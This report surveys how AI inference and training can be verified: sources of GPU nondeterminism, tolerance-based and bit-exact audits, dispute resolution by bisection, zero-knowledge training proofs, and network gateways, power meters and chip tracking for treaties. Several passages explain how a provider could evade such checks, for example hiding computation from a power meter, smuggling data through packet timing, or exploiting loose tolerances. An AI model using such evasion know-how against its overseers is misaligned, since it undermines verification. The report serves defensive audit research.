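Thinking Machines measured the problem in September 2025 by sending the same prompt 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B. At temperature zero, where every reply should have been the same, the model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 replies. After that, tiny numerical differences sometimes changed which token was chosen when the top candidates were nearly tied, and each changed token altered the text that followed.

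The main cause of differences between runs is the changing batch size described earlier. People often attribute them to a GPU's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices repeatedly, the result was identical in every bit.

Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A large batch has enough entries to keep all the GPU's cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums. In a small batch, the software may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial results. Grouping the terms differently can change the rounded total, as in the earlier example with 1230 and two 4s.

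A serving program makes many such choices as the batch size changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Results also depend on the hardware. The circuits that multiply matrices on an Nvidia GPU add a fixed number of products at a time, and software can't change how they do it. On the A100, for example, each operation adds eight products to a running total, and other generations group them differently. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials with built-in tables that vary by chip. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that two cards of the same type gave identical results even when they came from different hosting companies.

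### Accepting a tolerance

AFTUNE, the system that audits training in blocks, has to accept differences because a GPU does the original work and an ordinary processor checks it. Jin and colleagues measure the relative error of each recomputed set of values,

‖recomputed − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖ ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerance. The provider doesn't need special hardware or a deterministic version of its software.

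The error grows with the size of the block, because a longer recomputation accumulates more rounding differences. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it rose with both the number of layers and the number of steps. Larger blocks add less recording overhead for the provider but require a looser tolerance.

A loose tolerance can hide small deliberate changes, and how much this matters depends on the number format. Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. This was precise enough for checking training, where rounding errors in the weights stayed orders of magnitude below every harmful change that Jin and colleagues tested. But for inference, errors in honest runs were too large for any tolerance to reliably separate honest results from altered ones. Switching to float32, which has about seven digits, reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to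 10,000 and left a clear margin between honest and altered results. Jin and colleagues therefore call float32 the minimum for checking inference. The 64-bit format had even smaller errors, but the audit didn't need the extra precision.

This weakens the main argument for a tolerance, which is that the provider doesn't have to change its service. A provider that serves in 16 bits would have to switch to 32, which doubles the data the GPU reads on every pass. The slowdown could therefore easily exceed that of the faster deterministic methods described below.

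An auditor can keep the 16-bit format by averaging over many tokens, as Token-DiFR's score does, because a systematic deviation adds up while random errors don't. Karvonen and colleagues agree that on fixed hardware and software an auditor could rerun the model and check for an exact match. But they expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real providers use different GPUs and custom software.

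### Setting the limit

Tolerances have to be much wider in compound AI workflows, which chain model calls, document searches and outside tools, because two honest runs can produce different sentences. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested how well an auditor can check such a workflow by rerunning it several times.

The test used a small question-answering pipeline. A second model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between two lists measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The auditor accepted an answer if its median distance from the reruns was at most 0.608. Alimoğlu chose this limit using one set of questions and tested it on another. On the second set, the auditor accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to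 different questions.

It did badly against false answers to the right question. The auditor caught 3 of 29 with one rerun and only 2 with five. The median distance was 0.24 for the false answers and 0.088 for the honest ones, both far below the limit. More reruns didn't help because they only made the measured distances more precise.

Alimoğlu then calculated a separate limit for each answer from how much the reruns differed among themselves:

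limit = μ + σ,

where μ is the average distance between pairs of reruns and σ the standard deviation. If five reruns are 0.10 apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.04, the limit is 0.14, and an answer at 0.24 fails. This rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best fixed limit that also accepted all 15 caught only 9.

With three reruns instead of five, the new rule wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers, because three reruns give a poor estimate of the normal variation. The rule also missed a false answer that reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles. That answer was only 0.115 away from a correct one, since the distance mainly reflects a text's topic.

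The test used one synthetic pipeline and few trials, and Alimoğlu measured the new rule without deploying it. But the result fits with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that TOPLOC's fingerprints detected compressed models once the limit was fitted to each model. An auditor who relies on a tolerance should put as much effort into calibrating it as into enlarging the sample.

### What determinism costs in speed

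The direct way to make inference reproducible is to use batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are small programs that run on a GPU, and batch-invariant ones add numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. With them, Thinking Machines got the same reply in all 1,000 runs. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, an operator can now turn them on with a single setting.

Early versions of deterministic inference were slow. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, a job that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for the improved Thinking Machines version.

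The slowdown comes partly from no longer splitting sums when the batch is small, and partly from kernels that don't use the GPU's newest features. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of 194 trillion operations a second for a batch-invariant matrix multiplication and 527 trillion for the standard one. They also found that a server handling 11 requests dropped from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of the requests needed a deterministic reply, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

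LLM-42 avoids this by generating text at full speed and checking it afterwards:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens, say 64, with its ordinary fast kernels.
2. It runs the same tokens through the model again in one parallel pass. This pass always has the same shape, so its additions always happen in the same order.
3. If both agree on all the tokens, the server releases them. If they first disagree at token 40, it keeps the first 39, takes token 40 from the second pass and generates the rest again.
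4. It replaces the cached values from the fast run with those from the second pass, so that later tokens also start from a reproducible state.

The second pass determines every token that reaches the customer, so the reply no longer depends on the load. The two passes differ rarely enough for this to be practical. When Gond and colleagues made every request deterministic, the server regenerated 0% to 11% of the tokens, depending on the workload.

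LLM-42 is fastest when only a few requests need determinism. With 1 such request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens a second, almost as many as with none. An audit can't take full advantage of this, because marking only certain requests as deterministic would reveal to the provider which ones the auditor may check. When every request was deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads. In the other, it was 6% slower, which works out to about 40% slower than ordinary serving.

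Other designs keep most of the fast kernels and remove the batch's effect on results. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to one of a few repeatable shapes. Many kernels treat all requests in a batch alike, so with a fixed shape, a request gets the same result regardless of its position or the other requests in the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch.

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own. The results change because the serving program switches kernels or settings as the load changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that control these switches and fixes them before the service starts.

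| Method | Measured by | Cost relative to ordinary serving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 24% to 36% of throughput |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | *BlockLock* | more than twice the response time |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per token |
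| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more response time |
| Fixed choice of kernels | Xin and colleagues | 4% to 17% more time per token |

Gond and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights. Xin and colleagues spread larger models over four GPUs, where slower communication probably adds to the delay. The BlockLock figures are for batches of only four requests. The Detent figures are for settings tuned to each workload, and computation can take about four times as long with settings tuned for a different type of workload. The auditor also has to know the settings, since different ones can produce different bits.

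Even with these reservations, the overhead of determinism has fallen considerably in a little over a year. Beyond auditing, some providers may also want determinism to keep reinforcement learning stable. In reinforcement learning, one program generates text and another recomputes the probability of each token for training. If the two programs' probabilities differ, training can become unstable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that making them match bit for bit slowed training by a factor of 2.4. With Detent, a training step took at most 1.18 times as long as usual, and the run stayed stable where an ordinary one collapsed.

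### Recording the conditions instead

A provider may not need slower settings at all. If the batch size determines the order of additions, the provider can write down the batch size, and the auditor can then repeat the additions in the same order. Cankaya, who presented this result at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, lists what the auditor has to know:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the provider serves
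- how the provider splits the model across GPUs
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. (A server that reads some prompts while generating text for other requests also has to record which requests were doing which, and their lengths.)

With these conditions fixed, unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software gave bit-identical results on repeated runs. The number of neighboring requests affected the results, but their text did not. Results still varied for some models with weights compressed to integers, because their kernels let many cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which is unpredictable. The problem may lie in the kernel rather than the model, since one compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one kernel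 and identical results with another.

Auditors may need a fuller record to recompute the outputs of mixture-of-experts models. Several of these models gave identical results on repeated runs in Cankaya's tests. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that some such models limit how many tokens each block of weights can accept, so other text in the batch can affect which block processes a token. An auditor would need the whole batch to reproduce such a run.

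The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates Nvidia's chips, including their built-in tables and how they group and round additions. Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block. For Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced every value in the feed-forward block as computed on four types of GPU: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also matched all 71 million values it was compared with in the attention block, for a text of 4,000 tokens. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor.

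Imitating a GPU this way is slow, but practical for an auditor who checks only a sample. Cankaya considers an audit of 3,200 texts a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The audit would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server processors, and imitating the GPU would raise that to 30 or more.

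An exact match also supports the provider's statements about its hardware and software, because most false statements would make the recomputed bits differ. It is weaker evidence for the stated batch size, since some neighboring sizes gave identical results.

The program covers only Nvidia GPUs and hasn't yet reproduced a mixture-of-experts model. GPUs of the H100's generation sometimes process texts of under 250 tokens with proprietary kernels that the program can't imitate. Cankaya also didn't test training, where the backward pass often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although deterministic alternatives exist.

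For fine-tuning, the evidence comes from REPLAYAUDIT, which uses training signals to choose its sample. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, in bfloat16. To do this, the auditor has to restore the weights, the optimizer's averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the data and the learning schedule.

These steps trained only a small add-on to each model. Gensyn's Open-1B is still the best example of full training that has to match across different types of GPU, and its software ran at about a fifth of normal speed. A provider can avoid most of that slowdown by letting auditors rerun the work on the same type of hardware. AFTUNE already requires this for retraining from an earlier checkpoint.

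### Settling a dispute with one operation

When results are bit-exact, one honest party can expose a false result. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference service that fixes the GPU type for this reason. Anyone who suspects a reply can request a rerun inside a TEE, and a single differing byte shows the reply was false. OVIG, which accepts differences between GPUs, needs a committee with an honest majority.

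Exact matching also makes it practical to settle disputes by halving, the search described earlier in which two providers compare commitments until they find the first step where they disagree. A referee with a weak computer can run the search on a job of a million operations as follows.

1. The providers agree on the state before the first operation and disagree on the state after the last.
2. Each sends a hash of its state after operation 500,000. If the hashes match, the providers parted ways in the second half. If they differ, they did so in the first half.
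3. The referee repeats this at the middle of the remaining stretch. Say the providers part at operation 700,000. They agree at 500,000, disagree at 750,000, and agree at 625,000 and again at 687,500.
4. Each round halves the stretch. Ten rounds leave about 1,000 operations, and 20 leave one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
5. The providers now agree on everything that went into this operation but not on what came out. The referee redoes it and sees who was wrong.

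At 32 bytes per hash, the two providers send the referee less than two kilobytes during the search.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to machine learning from the work of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who developed it for ordinary programs. To speed up the search, each provider sends up to about 100 hashes at once instead of one per round. The referee first finds the training step where the providers' results diverge, then the operation within that step. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee can settle the dispute by checking the specification, and if they disagree about an input, by checking earlier hashes. The referee redoes the operation only if they agree on both, and doing so takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

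The providers don't have to save every state. If each saves 20 checkpoints and reruns only the disputed stretch, saving 20 more within it and so on, the reruns add up to

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + …

of the job, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints this falls to about 1%, but the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters would then take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

Without bit-exact results, the search would usually end at a harmless rounding difference between two honest providers. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote their own kernels, which compute the entries of a matrix product in parallel but add up the terms of each entry in the same order on every GPU. For Llama-3.1-8B on an A100, these kernels took 98% longer than standard ones for inference and 126% longer for fine-tuning.

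*TAO* (2025) keeps the search but allows a tolerance for each operation, so the providers can use different hardware. This makes the final decision harder, because the referee must compare the disputed result with a mathematical limit on the rounding error. Where that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes.

Running the job twice adds the most computing time. With the fine-tuning figure above, two providers together use about 4.5 times the computing time of one ordinary run, plus a few percent if there is a dispute. This is far less than the thousandfold overhead of proving a training step, and it covers the whole job rather than a sample. A client who uses the same type of GPU for both runs could avoid much of the slowdown and use little more than double the computing time of one ordinary run.

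Two providers that collude can still return the same false result, and two that rent machines in the same data center might share a fault. Both providers also need the model and the data, which rules out most companies that keep their weights secret.

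## Whether light evidence is enough for governments and treaty partners

A company that won't show its weights to another provider won't show them to a foreign inspector either. Audits by a regulator or a rival state raise two new problems. The provider may accept almost any financial loss to complete one forbidden training run, so the penalties that deter a cost-cutting company may not deter it. The audits described so far also check only the work that the provider declares, so a lab could pass every one of them while training a second, undeclared model.

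Current rules on large training runs rely on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify the models that pose the greatest risk. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that treaties on other dangerous technologies usually come with inspections. Inspectors check nuclear material and declared chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification regime since it took effect in 1975. The engineering firm Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the pacing called for in 2026 would need such checks too.

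The auditor has two separate tasks: to show that the declared work was as declared, and to show that nothing else ran, either on the provider's declared chips or on hidden ones.

### Proving the declared run

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to check the pretraining of a large model while keeping its weights and architecture secret. Xia and colleagues cite the proposal as a blueprint for verifying frontier training. The method is meant to add less than 10% to the cost of training, since few developers would accept a doubling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report led by the US research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimated the training overhead of existing proof methods at about 500,000 times.

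The blueprint keeps the overhead low by committing to the whole run and proving only a sample of it:

1. Before training, the provider publishes a hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The provider runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the commitment to code that really runs on its GPUs.
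3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six arrays of values in every layer at every step. The provider adds these roots to a public chain of hashes.
4. Devices on the cables between servers hash the traffic that passes through. Ideally the auditor owns these devices, but network cards with signed firmware could serve at first.
5. The auditor picks a training step and some of its values. The provider reruns the step from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that the values match the commitments and follow from one another.

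The network devices are necessary because the provider computes all the other hashes itself, and could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never happened while its GPUs did something else. The devices mean that an invented record would also have to match the data that crossed the cables.

The proof covers the 16-bit floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so the provider doesn't need an integer version of its model. But rounding rules out Freivalds' check, and proving every multiplication in a step would take roughly 100,000 times as much work as the blueprint allows. The auditor therefore tests random entries of each matrix product. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing a change that affects 1% of the product is about 1 in 10²⁰. Catching a change to 0.1% with the same confidence takes ten times as many entries, and a change to a handful of values would usually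 go undetected.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the following overheads for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that training it costs $100 million.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making training bit-exact | 1.6% to 8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Hashing on the GPUs | 0.5% to 1.5% | estimate for optimized software |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | under 0.1% | calculation |
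| Proving a sample | about 0.33% | estimate |

The overhead of determinism grows with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, so longer texts could push the total past 10%. Frontier runs also often split single matrix products among the GPUs in a server. Deterministic settings for the communication this requires reduce bandwidth by at least 64%, which could add 6% to 10% to each step. The team proposes a custom routine to avoid this loss.

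### What the sample can establish

The proving budget of about $326,000 pays for 10,000 checks of single operations and about 600 checks of one or more layers, but only 10 proofs of a complete training step. Each complete proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. If the provider tampered with one step out of 100,000, the ten complete proofs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering it. The smaller checks add little to that chance, because each covers only a fraction of a step.

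Storage also limits the sample, since keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The provider could instead save occasional checkpoints and retrain from them when challenged, as in AFTUNE.

Much less evidence is enough to check how much computation the declared run used. A larger model wouldn't fit the dimensions of the committed weights, and extra training steps would show up as extra rounds of traffic between the servers. Suppose the provider secretly trains on α times as much data as it declared. A share 1 − 1/α of its steps then uses examples that aren't in the committed dataset. If the auditor opens the inputs of Q random steps, it detects this with probability

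1 − α^(−Q).

Seven openings give a 99% chance of catching a provider that doubled its data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in total. Each step's proof can also update a running count of operations and fail if the count exceeds an agreed limit.

If the blueprint works, a treaty that only caps the size of training runs could rely on light evidence for the declared run. Light evidence would not be enough if the treaty also had to rule out a small, deliberate change to what the model learns.

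### What exists so far

Of the overheads in the table, the team measured only those for determinism. The team also lists 13 open problems, of which the riskiest is proving the backward pass. Nobody has yet done this for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic, and a fundamental obstacle would mean redesigning the protocol.

The network devices don't exist yet either. They would have to hash at least 400 gigabits a second, and the auditor would need a reliable way to match bytes on the cable to the values in the provider's record. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to a model's values as they cross the network, and they treat building one as a long-term goal. The blueprint doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or traffic between GPUs in the same server.

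Chips occasionally corrupt data without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so an inspector could wrongly accuse a state of cheating, and a state that did cheat could blame faulty chips.

The team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips. The 36-month estimate depends on progress on most of the open problems at once. In the Manifund funding request *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), Paul Wang writes that if the project fails, the most likely reason is that no protocol turns out to be both secure and affordable.

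### Watching what enters and leaves

Even a perfect proof of the declared run doesn't show what the provider's other GPUs were doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* by trying to make hidden work useless, since a secretly trained model is worth little if neither it nor its answers can leave the building.

One design puts a gateway on every link between the data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes all traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes, while the provider stores the contents. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the provider has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared computations. If a hidden model produced one of the chosen replies, rerunning the declared model should give a different result.

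A provider could still smuggle out information through packet timing or through header fields whose values it can choose. The gateway therefore changes the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. The two sides generate these numbers jointly, using a procedure like a coin flip, so that neither controls them.

Rival states may be unable to agree on a chip that both trust, which is a problem for any treaty that relies on attestation. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by using passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light. The splitters let the provider see everything the gateway sends to the auditor and confirm that it contains only correct hashes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar arrangement for the secure facility, which would release its findings only in a format agreed in advance.

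The gateway exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo is already working on a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s.

The method also has gaps. Inspectors have to watch the building for secret cables and transmitters, and the gateway doesn't stop anyone from hiding messages in incoming prompts. How much a leak matters depends on the size of the secret. At one kilobyte a second, a model's 405 billion weights would take about 26 years to smuggle out, while a one-megabyte program written by that model would take 17 minutes.

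*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, also from ICML 2026, proposes checking whether a data center's work is split into separate compartments. Inference naturally splits this way but frontier training does not, so an auditor could rule out frontier training without seeing confidential data or stopping the provider from serving customers.

### What a power meter can exclude

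Every operation uses energy, so extra work should show up on a meter outside the machine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a provider could still hide. The total energy the meter records is

E = r·C + r′·C′ + E₀,

where C is the number of declared operations, C′ the number of hidden ones, r and r′ the energy each kind takes per operation, and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as idle power. The auditor knows E and C, but the provider can influence all the rest.

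On an Nvidia A100, an operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even if the auditor knows that the declared work ran in a certain 16-bit format, the range is still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others. A provider can run the declared work on numbers that take less energy and use the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations, which take as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

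Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work has to fit both the energy saved and the time left over, so as a share of the same capacity it can be at most the smaller of

h·(2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 and 2·(1 − h).

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about idle power, and the 2 is there because the chip can run 8-bit operations twice as fast. The worst case is h = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16. The meter then can't rule out a hidden workload with about 16% more operations than the machine could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else.

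This is an upper bound that a real cheater may not reach. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The next table shows how the bound falls as the auditor learns or assumes more.

| What the auditor has | Hidden work it can't exclude |
| --- | --- |
| Power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The same, plus a rerun of the declared work | about 1 |
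| The same, plus the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The same, assuming hidden work uses as much energy per operation as a tested language model layer | 0.071 |
| The same, assuming the chip was never cold | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work shows how much energy it should have taken with the actual data. This hardly helps by itself, because the energy per operation also depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed. An antenna beside the rack might measure the clock speed, but no method is ready for use. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the auditor's chips use almost the same energy as the provider's. If the two sets of chips come from different manufacturers, the figure could be about 0.54.

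The drop from 0.34 to 0.059 comes from assumptions about the cheat rather than from better evidence. For example, the tested layer used about five times as much energy per operation as the most efficient 8-bit work.

Still, combining a meter with recomputation makes sense. Kimpson and colleagues have to assume that the declared work took place, because a meter can't show that it did. A rerun can test that assumption, but the meter remains useful because a rerun can't reveal work that nobody declared.

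The remaining uncertainty is large for a treaty. If the same shares applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, a share of 0.34 would allow hidden work equal to the capacity of 34,000 chips, about twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even a share of 0.059 would allow hidden work equal to the capacity of 5,900 chips. It is unclear whether the shares would hold at such a site, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and used the chips' own energy counters rather than an external meter.

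### Chips nobody has declared

Better evidence from a declared data center can't reveal a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an AI treaty into three problems: controlling the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing.

Inspectors can control monitored chips more easily because they can cut the power to the whole site as a last resort. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. For instance, only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

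Large hidden sites are fairly easy to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. A program for spotting data centers in such images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container.

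Those limits assume that nobody is hiding sites. If a state does hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten say that facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in one public database, 15.7 million have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Such a site could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days if each of its 10,000 H100s performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A smaller site could also matter. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that a small share of undeclared computing may be enough to keep training going when most of the work can run on declared machines.

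### What is ready now

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop that the research organization FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety. According to FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods, is commercially useful, and would help developers detect tampering by insiders.

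Light evidence of this kind may soon be enough for regulators supervising a company that wants to keep its license and customers, but treaty partners need more. The workshop's summary leaves evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, to future research. According to the summary, attestation from trusted hardware is also unlikely to be sufficient on its own when a hostile state controls the data center.

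Baker and colleagues recommend using six largely independent approaches together, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to defeat the others. One relies on security features built into AI chips. Two use separate monitoring devices, such as network taps and power sensors. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. States could use some of the personnel-based approaches without new hardware, and these may also be the best way to discover hidden sites. Much of the technology for the other approaches still has to be built and tested against determined attackers.

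The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that verification of AI work in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would require governments to install special verification hardware in existing data centers and build another data center, inspected by both sides, where they could check confidential records without revealing them.
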